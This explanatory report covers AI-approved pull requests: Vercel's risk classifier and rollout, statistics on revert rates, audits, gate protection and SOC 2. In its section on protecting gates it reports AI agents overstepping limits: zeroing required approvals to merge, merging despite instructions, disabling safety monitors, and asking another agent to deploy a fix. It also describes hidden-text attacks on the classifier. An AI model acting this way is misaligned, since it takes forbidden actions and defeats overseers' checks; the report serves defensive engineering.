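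The model must first quote lines from the diff as evidence, then give its reasoning and a summary of the changes, and state the risk level last. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so it can use the quoted lines when it chooses the risk level. If the risk level came first, the model could choose it from the title and then find quotes to support it.

Vercel tuned the classifier to over-flag, because a wrong "high" causes only an unnecessary review, while a wrong "low" lets risky code through unread. It labels 93 percent of data-integrity changes and 92 percent of security changes high-risk, compared with 0.2 percent of styling changes. The remaining 7 to 8 percent in the first two groups still get a low-risk label. The classifier also defaults to "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, which works against the over-flagging. In the online shop, deleting the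 gift-certificate function would have looked harmless, because the evidence that it was unsafe was in a configuration file that the change didn't touch.

Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high-risk, and a change to any path with designated code owners always needs human review. The second rule matters more for safety because it can catch a security change that the model mislabels, provided someone has designated owners for that path.

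### Three phases and the conditions for stopping

In the first phase, the classifier labelled every change, but the labels appeared only in an informational check and nothing depended on them. Vercel compared the labels with its own risk assessments and revised the prompt for about three weeks, until the labels were accurate enough to show to the engineers.

In the second phase, an agent made the labels prominent by posting each one, with the reasons for it, as a comment on the change. The comment included a link marked "Incorrect?" for engineers who disagreed. The team investigated each report and added the classifier's real mistakes to its test set. Some products now include a similar stage. Copilot can post its assessment of whether a change deserves approval, but according to GitHub, the assessment doesn't count towards merging until an administrator turns approvals on.

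In the third step, enforcement, the agent approved low-risk changes, which satisfied the repository's approval requirement. High-risk changes got a warning and still needed a person's approval. Authors could ask a colleague to review any change, but low-risk changes no longer had to wait for a human review.

Agreement with human reviewers is a weak test of whether a gate is ready to leave the silent phase, because people approve nearly everything. In Reviewsaur's data, reviewers formally requested changes on only one merged change in 23, so a bot that approved every change without reading it would agree with them about 96 percent of the time. Rewind used this test and required 90 percent agreement after a week of silent running. It later found that people agreed with about 99 percent of its bot's approvals, which is weaker evidence than it sounds for the same reason. A team can learn more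 from the changes to which a person objected, by counting how many of them the gate would have approved.

A team can also use the silent phase to work out the rules for automatic approval. Ona, which sells the review agent it uses, spent two weeks looking for changes where the human reviewer had added only approval to the agent's review. Stark (2026) explains in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that the company turned what those changes had in common into six criteria, including fewer than 1,000 changed lines and no database migration. An automated check applies the criteria, because developers who classified their own changes would be tempted to call them low-risk.

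Before its experiment started, Vercel also wrote down what would end it:

- a revert rate above 5.1 percent, three times the baseline
- more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, also meant to be three times the baseline
- a negative turn in how the engineers felt about it

Fixing the conditions early makes it harder to explain away a bad result later. But the revert limit was very loose. Low-risk changes in this repository have a revert rate of about 0.4 percent. If half of all changes skipped review and the other half kept their usual revert rate of about 3 percent, about 7 percent of the skipped changes would have had to be reverted before the overall rate reached 5.1 percent. That is about 18 times the usual rate for low-risk changes. A limit on the skipped changes alone is far more sensitive, and Vercel mentions a 1 percent safety threshold for them in its results.

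### What happened at Vercel

Vercel reports that 58 percent of changes now merge without a human reviewer. In its experiment, 671 of 1,184 low-risk changes (57 percent) skipped review, which must be a smaller share of all changes. The 58 percent figure therefore either covers only low-risk changes or comes from a later period. The rollback figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the limit of 7.2 a week implies a baseline of 2.4, while the results give 2.8.

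The team reverted none of the 671 changes that skipped review, and 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed anyway. Rollbacks fell to 1.9 a week, and none involved an automatically approved change. Only one rollback followed an incident. A change to how the site redirects visitors had caused that incident, and a person had approved the change after the classifier flagged it as high-risk.

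That case shows that a correct flag achieves nothing if the reviewer misses the fault, but one incident can't show whether people or the classifier are more reliable. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, makes a similar but even weaker argument in *AI is approving our pull requests*. It points out that people had approved every past product change that caused an outage, but people had presumably also approved nearly all the changes that didn't.

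Average merge time at Vercel fell from 29 to 10.9 hours, but a few very slow changes dominate that average. The median was 0.5 hours for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for reviewed ones, so the typical saving was under two hours. At the 90th percentile, where changes take days to merge, those that skipped review merged 58.3 hours sooner.

Merges per author rose by 46 percent, but authors can raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Ona's merges more than tripled in four weeks with almost the same number of contributors, and Stark notes that the policy led engineers to submit smaller changes. Ona changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time, and published no revert figures.

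Vercel hoped reviewers would use the saved time to review risky changes, and the evidence is mixed. Reviewers' load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3 to 27.2 percent. But the agent's warning may have prompted some of those concerns, and the share of high-risk changes that got a cursory approval barely changed, from 12.4 to 11.9 percent.

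### How much zero reverts can show

Zero reverts in 671 changes doesn't mean that the true revert rate is zero. Vercel gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent, using a standard method called the Wilson interval. The method keeps every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, the highest such *p* satisfies

p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *n* is the number of changes. Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives

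p = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 671 changes this is 3.84 / 674.84, or 0.57 percent. As a check, if the true rate were 0.57 percent, 671 changes would produce no reverts only about 2 percent of the time (0.9943⁶⁷¹).

The same formula helps show how much other companies' clean records prove. Intercom's pilot covered just over 100 changes. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the messaging company Customer.io had no production incidents after more than 500 AI-approved changes.

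| Company | Changes approved by AI | Event counted | Number seen | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (pilot) | 100 | Reverts | 0 | 3.7% |
| Customer.io | 500 | Production incidents | 0 | 0.8% |
| Vercel | 671 | Reverts | 0 | 0.6% |

A true revert rate of twice Vercel's 1.7 percent baseline would still fall within the Intercom pilot's bound. Customer.io's bound looks tighter, but incidents are much rarer than reverts, so 500 changes without an incident are less surprising than 500 without a revert.

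Vercel had too few reverts to show whether review made a difference. Two of its 1,184 low-risk changes were reverted, both in the reviewed group of 513. If review made no difference, each revert would be equally likely to land on any change, and the chance of both landing in the reviewed group would be (513/1,184) × (512/1,183), or about 19 percent, so the result could easily be random.

The data can't rule out substantial harm either. If skipping review doubled the chance of a revert, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 8 percent of the time. Vercel correctly reports that skipping review made "no measurable difference", but an experiment of this size could have detected only a very large difference.

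A standard formula gives the number of changes each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two revert rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a doubling from 0.39 to 0.78 percent requires about 6,000 changes in each group, or 12,000 in total. Even if all 400 of the repository's weekly changes were low-risk, collecting that many would take 30 weeks.

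Measuring a more common outcome takes far fewer changes. Suppose the team counted every defect found, whether or not anyone reverted the change, and 4 percent of reviewed changes had one. Detecting a doubling to 8 percent would take about 550 changes per group, which is close to the number Vercel had.

### Who chose the groups, and what reverts leave out

Engineers at Vercel decided whether to ask for a review, and they had good reason to ask when a change worried them, so the reviewed changes may have been riskier from the start. In that case, a good result for the changes that skipped review would reflect the engineers' judgement as much as the classifier's accuracy. Some teams also kept reviewing everything to share knowledge, and their code may differ from the rest. Adams and colleagues face a similar problem with RADAR's low incident rate, because RADAR selects the changes that look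 safest.

Intercom reports a revert rate of 0.53 percent for AI-written backend code and 5.39 percent for human-written code. This comparison is harder to interpret because it groups changes by author rather than by reviewer, and people may keep the difficult work for themselves.

Vercel's figures allow a rough estimate of how many defects a revert count could miss. Reviewers formally requested corrections on 0.9 percent of low-risk changes. If that means 0.9 percent of all 1,184 low-risk changes, they requested corrections on about 11 of the 513 they reviewed. At that rate, they would have requested corrections on about 14 of the 671 changes that skipped review, but the team reverted none of the 671. Some of those 14 requests might have been about taste, but others might have been about faults that are still in the code, or problems that will slow later work without causing a revert.

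### A stronger test

Random assignment would remove the authors' choice from the comparison. After the classifier labels a change low-risk, a program would decide at random whether it needs human review. Meta has run randomized trials in code review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes experiments with tens of thousands of engineers in which one group saw AI-suggested fixes and a control group did not. The first two were safety trials to check that the suggestions didn't slow reviews down before Meta released the feature to everyone.

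Authors in the "no review" group should still be able to ask for a review, but the team has to count their changes in the group to which the program assigned them. Otherwise the worrying changes would move to the reviewed group and bring back the original bias. If 43 percent of the "no review" group asked for a review anyway, as at Vercel, the difference between the groups would shrink, and detecting a doubling would take about 16,000 changes per group instead of 6,000.

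Blind audits find defects that did not lead to a revert. A team draws a random sample of merged changes, some reviewed and some not, and gives them to engineers who don't know which are which. If the auditors read 300 changes that had skipped review and found no serious defects, the upper bound on the rate of serious defects in such changes would be about 1.3 percent. At $60 a review, reading those 300 changes would cost $18,000. The 1.3 percent figure is valid only if the auditors catch every serious defect, and it roughly doubles if they catch half.

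A team can measure how much a gate or an auditor catches by seeding defects, that is, planting them on purpose. The test has to include sound changes as well, because a gate that rejects more than half of the sound work will catch most defects without much skill. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, planted 65 defects in a set of analysis tools. Automatic checks let 47 of them through, and a reviewing agent then stopped 46 of those. But the agent also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes.

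Small sets of seeded changes can give misleading results. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) warns that 35 correct changes give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. Two false alarms in 35, for example, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. Running the same few changes many times doesn't solve this, because repeated reviews of one change are less informative than reviews of different changes. *We Fixed the Scorer First* planted defects in only eight cases, and its main result disappeared once the analysis accounted for the repetition. A team with limited time should plant one defect in each of 50 changes rather than run five changes ten times each.

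### Signs that a gate is failing

Weekly revert counts are too small to give much warning. If 230 changes a week skip review and 0.39 percent of them need reverting, the team will see about one revert a week on average, and three or more in about one week in 16 by chance alone. The team will learn more from reading each reverted change than from watching the rate, and other warning signs may appear sooner.

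| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A revert or incident traces back to an automatically approved change | The gate misses a certain kind of fault | Pause automatic approval for that kind of change and add the case to the test set |
| Audits find defects in skipped changes while reverts stay flat | People fix faults with further changes, or haven't noticed them | Tighten the criteria and count follow-up fixes as well as reverts |
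| The gate misses more seeded defects than before | The model, the prompt or the codebase has changed | Go back to silent labels until the gate passes its test set |
| The share of low-risk labels jumps | The mix of work has shifted, or authors have learned what gets through | Read a sample of the newly low-risk changes and correct the criteria |
| Engineers dispute more high-risk labels | The gate stops too much sound work | Sample the flagged changes and narrow the rule or instruction responsible |
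| The reviewing agent reports fewer and fewer problems | People have told it to ignore too many kinds of finding | Make each such exception expire unless someone justifies it again |
| People approve flagged changes within minutes | Reviewers have too many flags, or trust the agent's comments too much | Flag fewer harmless changes and test reviewers with seeded defects |
| Reviews time out or return no verdict | The model or the service behind it is failing | Send those changes to a person and alert the gate's owner |

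Several companies have built some of these responses into their systems. Adams and colleagues write that Meta can pause automation for a single use case after an incident and leave the rest running. For a change named in an incident report, Rewind's system shows whether the bot approved it and retrieves the original verdict. Rewind's exceptions expire after 90 days, and each quarter someone reads a sample of the bot's comments to check for drift. Stark reports that Ona treats replacing the model as a change to the approval policy and requires sign-off from the head of product design and engineering. Teams should also repeat the silent phase with a new model.

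## Protecting the gates and recording who approved

These measurements mean little if agents can change the gates meant to check them. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how that happened at Bashi AI, a London startup whose coding agents work through its developers' own GitHub accounts. The technical lead's account could approve changes, merge them and edit branch protection, the settings that require an approval or a passing check. On September 29, 2026, an agent's script used that access to set required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the setting ten seconds later.

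A gate constrains an agent only if the agent can't change the rule, the code that checks it or the verdict. Telling the agent to leave them alone isn't enough. In August, a Bashi AI agent merged two pull requests despite instructions to do research and take no action. The company later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 of them existed only as text, and software fully enforced just three. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding tasks (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

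### Separate accounts and settings out of reach

GSA's *Separation of Duties in a DevOps/DevSecOps Model* (2022), guidance for a US government agency, describes separation of duties as the principle that nobody should hold enough privileges to misuse a system alone. An account used by a person or an agent breaks this principle if it can write a change, approve other people's changes and switch off the approval rule.

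The basic remedy is to give each agent its own account, with only the permissions its job requires, and to let only people change the protection settings. On GitHub, however, the permission that lets an account open a pull request also lets it submit a review, so one agent could still write a change and another could supply the required approval.

Manji proposes closing the gap with a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for each part of the repository. If the file names only people and GitHub requires an owner's approval, agents can still review, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. A team that wants agents to approve changes to some files can leave those files without an owner. The online shop might do this for its help pages while naming owners for the payments folder and the code-owners file itself.

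An agent could also add code after a person approves. GitHub can dismiss an approval when someone pushes new commits, and can require that someone other than the latest pusher approve the latest version. Between September 28 and October 16, GitHub dismissed approvals on a quarter of Bashi AI's changes because the code had changed since the approval. Often the only difference was an update from the main version or a reordering of the commit history, so the protection also makes people do some reviews with almost nothing new to check.

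An agent can get around its own limits by persuading other agents to act for it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an agent that investigates incidents at Anthropic. It can read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. The first agent's permissions had worked as designed, so a team that checks each agent's permissions separately would have missed this route.

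### Changes to the gate itself

Many teams keep their tests, CI settings, risk criteria and reviewer prompts in the same repository as the code, so an agent can weaken a gate with an ordinary pull request. *Unauthorised Change*, a risk description from the financial-industry open-source group FINOS, classifies both tampering with build pipelines and directly editing the live system as unauthorised changes.

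A person should therefore approve any change to these files. Branch protection isn't enough, because it identifies a required check by name. Bashi AI's required check was called "test". On October 7 the company split it into several parallel jobs and gave a final job the old name so that the rule would still work. An agent could likewise name a job that does nothing "test", and GitHub would report a pass. If the pipeline runs with the main version's settings, a change can't rewrite its own checks, so this method won't work until someone merges the new settings.

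Tests are harder to protect because nearly every good change adds some. If each new test needed a person's approval, almost nothing could merge automatically. A workable compromise is to let agents add test files but require a person's approval for any edit to an existing one, even an added line, since one line can skip a test. The same applies to shared test settings, which can affect every test.

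An agent can also influence an agent-judged gate without editing it, by putting text in the change that misleads the judge. Vercel removes invisible characters before its risk classifier reads a change, because they can carry hidden instructions that GitHub preserves. Vercel also never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. Whenever it deploys the classifier, it runs three attacks that use misleading text and requires the classifier to resist all of them. Three attacks are a small test, and Vercel cites research in which attackers got past 12 published defences at least 71 percent of the time.

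An attacker would aim to get a high-risk change labelled low-risk, so Vercel understates the danger when it says that a successful attack could at worst get one low-risk change approved. Vercel's fixed rule for files with designated owners is better protection because no text in the change can alter it.

### The Bashi AI audit

Bashi AI makes credit-analysis software and was preparing for an outside audit, so it had to explain how every change reached its product. Manji, the technical lead, examined all 786 pull requests the company merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Three people worked on the code, and Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code in parallel. Some sessions wrote code, others reviewed the engineers' changes and submitted approvals, and another merged the changes.

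For each merge, a script checked GitHub's records to see whether, before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact final version and the required check had passed on that version. Manji then searched the saved transcripts of about 2,200 agent sessions for commands that submitted approvals or merged changes, and matched them to GitHub's events. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

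The company stopped suspending its rules on October 3. From then on, 263 changes merged into the main version, not counting automatic dependency updates. All of them met both conditions, but for 71 (27 percent), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as ordinary ones from the technical lead. Markers in 57 of the 71 changes also showed that an agent had helped write them.

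Manji made some of the decisions and had an agent submit them, and left others to agents with instructions to review critically. Manji didn't record who made each decision, so nobody can tell how many of the 71 changes a person chose to accept.

The other 192 changes had an engineer's approval, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer said review agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then the engineer checks the findings and decides what to post. Agents may have submitted some of those approvals too, so 71 is a minimum.

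The study covers one small company, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji also directed the agents, held the administrator rights, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The 27 percent figure therefore does not show how common the practice is elsewhere. The finding about GitHub's records applies more widely, because any agent that uses a person's login will leave the same record as that person.

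The audit also found problems that a count of approvals would miss:

- On October 1, with enforcement off, a merge script read the wrong status and logged four changes as having passed. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before its merge. The company's change log, which agents helped write, repeated the error.
- On October 14, an agent merged seven changes into working branches in 58 seconds. Six had approvals for an earlier version, and their checks hadn't started. The company's rules covered only the main and production branches, so this was allowed, and the combined change got a new approval and a passing check before it reached the main version.
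- One engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded plain approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

A reviewer whose approval depends on a condition should request changes and approve only after the author has met the condition. Merge scripts should read the result of the named check for the exact version they are about to merge, as Bashi AI's script now does. Three days after the study period, though, the company's agents were still using the technical lead's account.

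### Copilot's approvals

In September 2026, GitHub began letting teams count an approval from its agent, Copilot, towards the number a repository requires. Copilot approves under its own name, which avoids the confusion at Bashi AI. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can forbid it across an enterprise or leave the choice to each organisation or repository. A repository's administrators can also limit the file paths that Copilot may approve. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and someone then has to request another review.

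In *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, Smith (2026) suggests letting Copilot approve changes to documentation and test fixtures while people approve changes to authentication and payments. Documentation is a sensible start, but fixtures are riskier because they hold the data that tests use. For example, changing the expected tax amount in a fixture can weaken a test as easily as editing the test itself.

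A team should also find out whether Copilot can approve Copilot's work. GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot could automatically review changes by bots, including its own coding agent. According to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, where a repository requires approvals, the person who assigned a task to that agent cannot approve the result, so a second person has to review it. If Copilot's approval counts instead, a developer could assign a task and merge the result without involving anyone else. Neither of GitHub's announcements mentions a rule against this, so an administrator should test it on an unimportant repository before turning approvals on.

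### What the auditing standard requires

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an independent accountant examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to manage changes to its software, data, infrastructure and procedures in a way that meets its objectives, including by authorising, designing, documenting, testing, approving and implementing them.

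Vercel argues that such frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes and don't specifically require a person to review a colleague's work. The wording of CC8.1 supports this. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) lists "points of focus" under CC8.1, such as having a process to approve changes before implementing them and another for emergency changes. None of these points mentions peer review or specifies who must approve a change, and an audit doesn't have to assess whether a company addresses every point.

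But the same document defines security to include controls that prevent or detect attempts to get around the segregation of duties (another name for separation of duties). The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and the audit firm Wolf & Company, in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, reads the revision as stressing that nobody should approve or test their own work. Another firm, AAFCPAs (2023), points out that the criteria didn't change and that points of focus are considerations, not criteria. So a company has some freedom in how it separates duties, but it should expect its auditor to ask about them.

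In *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, the audit firm Sensiba says it expects at least two people to take part in every code change. It gives four ways to achieve this, including enforced peer review, enforced approval of each release, and denying developers the access to release their own code. By that standard, Vercel is right that colleagues needn't review every change, but a second person must still take part in each one at some point. Vercel says it remained SOC 2 compliant throughout its experiment, though it doesn't describe how its auditor assessed the automatic approvals.

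In a SOC 2 audit, a company's objectives also include the commitments it has made to customers in contracts and public statements. If the online shop has promised its business customers that two engineers review every change, it has to keep the promise or change it, even though CC8.1 doesn't mention two engineers. Other rules may be stricter. Meta, for example, excludes code under Sarbanes-Oxley controls from automatic approval.

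Vercel also argues that its classifier improves the audit trail because it gives reasons for every risk label, whereas people often approved changes without comment. Those reasons give an auditor more to examine, but they document only how the model classified the change. The auditor still needs other records to see whether the tests ran and whether the company had authorised the model to make that decision.

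Stark explains that Ona's agent can approve a low-risk change, but a person always merges it, and the company treats the merge as the approval event for SOC 2. Every change therefore has a named person who accepted it. However, Stark also says that engineers merge as soon as the agent approves, while they still have the work in mind. This suggests that engineers often merge their own changes, in which case only one person has taken part. An auditor who expects two people would need to find the second elsewhere, perhaps in how Ona approves releases.

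A merge identifies a person only if no agent can use that person's account. GitHub's records list Bashi AI's technical lead as having made 317 merges between September 28 and October 16, but agent sessions issued the command or ran the script for at least 262 of them, so Ona's arrangement would have proved very little there.

By the end of Manji's study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where an auditor would probably examine them. Manji plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description the company gives its auditor. Disclosure is better than letting the auditor assume a person made each decision, but it can't recover decisions nobody recorded. Before introducing automatic approval, a team should show its auditor the planned policy and a sample record.

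### What each record should hold

A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers how well controls worked throughout a period, so a team may need to explain a merge months later. By then, the tools' own records may be gone. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after about 30 days, and GitHub's settings page shows only the current protection rules. The audit log would have shown earlier rules, but Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't include API access to it.

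The team therefore has to save its own copy somewhere agents can't edit it. Clinton writes that Anthropic sends every automated approval, tool call and message between agents to a central security log, and that people review a sample of the approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Where a rule depends on a person's judgement, that person should enter the decision through an account no agent can use, because an agent's statement that someone approved is not independent evidence.

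The table adapts the fields that Manji proposes and adds the versions of the policy, model and prompt. No auditor has assessed Manji's proposal yet. The examples are for the shop's tax fix.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact commit and the branch it merged into | Final commit of the tax fix, into main |
| Author | The agent, its session and the person who requested the work | Coding agent, session 812, at a developer's request |
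| Policy | The version of the approval rules, the risk tier and the reason for it | Version 14; one person required because the change affects tax |
| Checks | Each required run, its start and finish times, its result and the jobs it contained | Unit tests and type check passed before approval |
| Agent review | The model and prompt versions, the verdict and all findings, including dismissed ones | Passed; one finding about gift cards, fixed |
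| Decision | Who decided, when, and under what authority | Owner of the checkout code, in person |
| Basis | What the decider read and what they left to agents or tests | Read the function and its test; left style to the linter |
| Submission | The account or session that filed the approval | The owner's account, which no agent can use |
| Merge | The account or script that merged the change, and on whose instruction | Merge queue, after the owner's approval |
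| Exceptions | Any rule that someone suspended, who did it, why, for how long, and who approved it | None |
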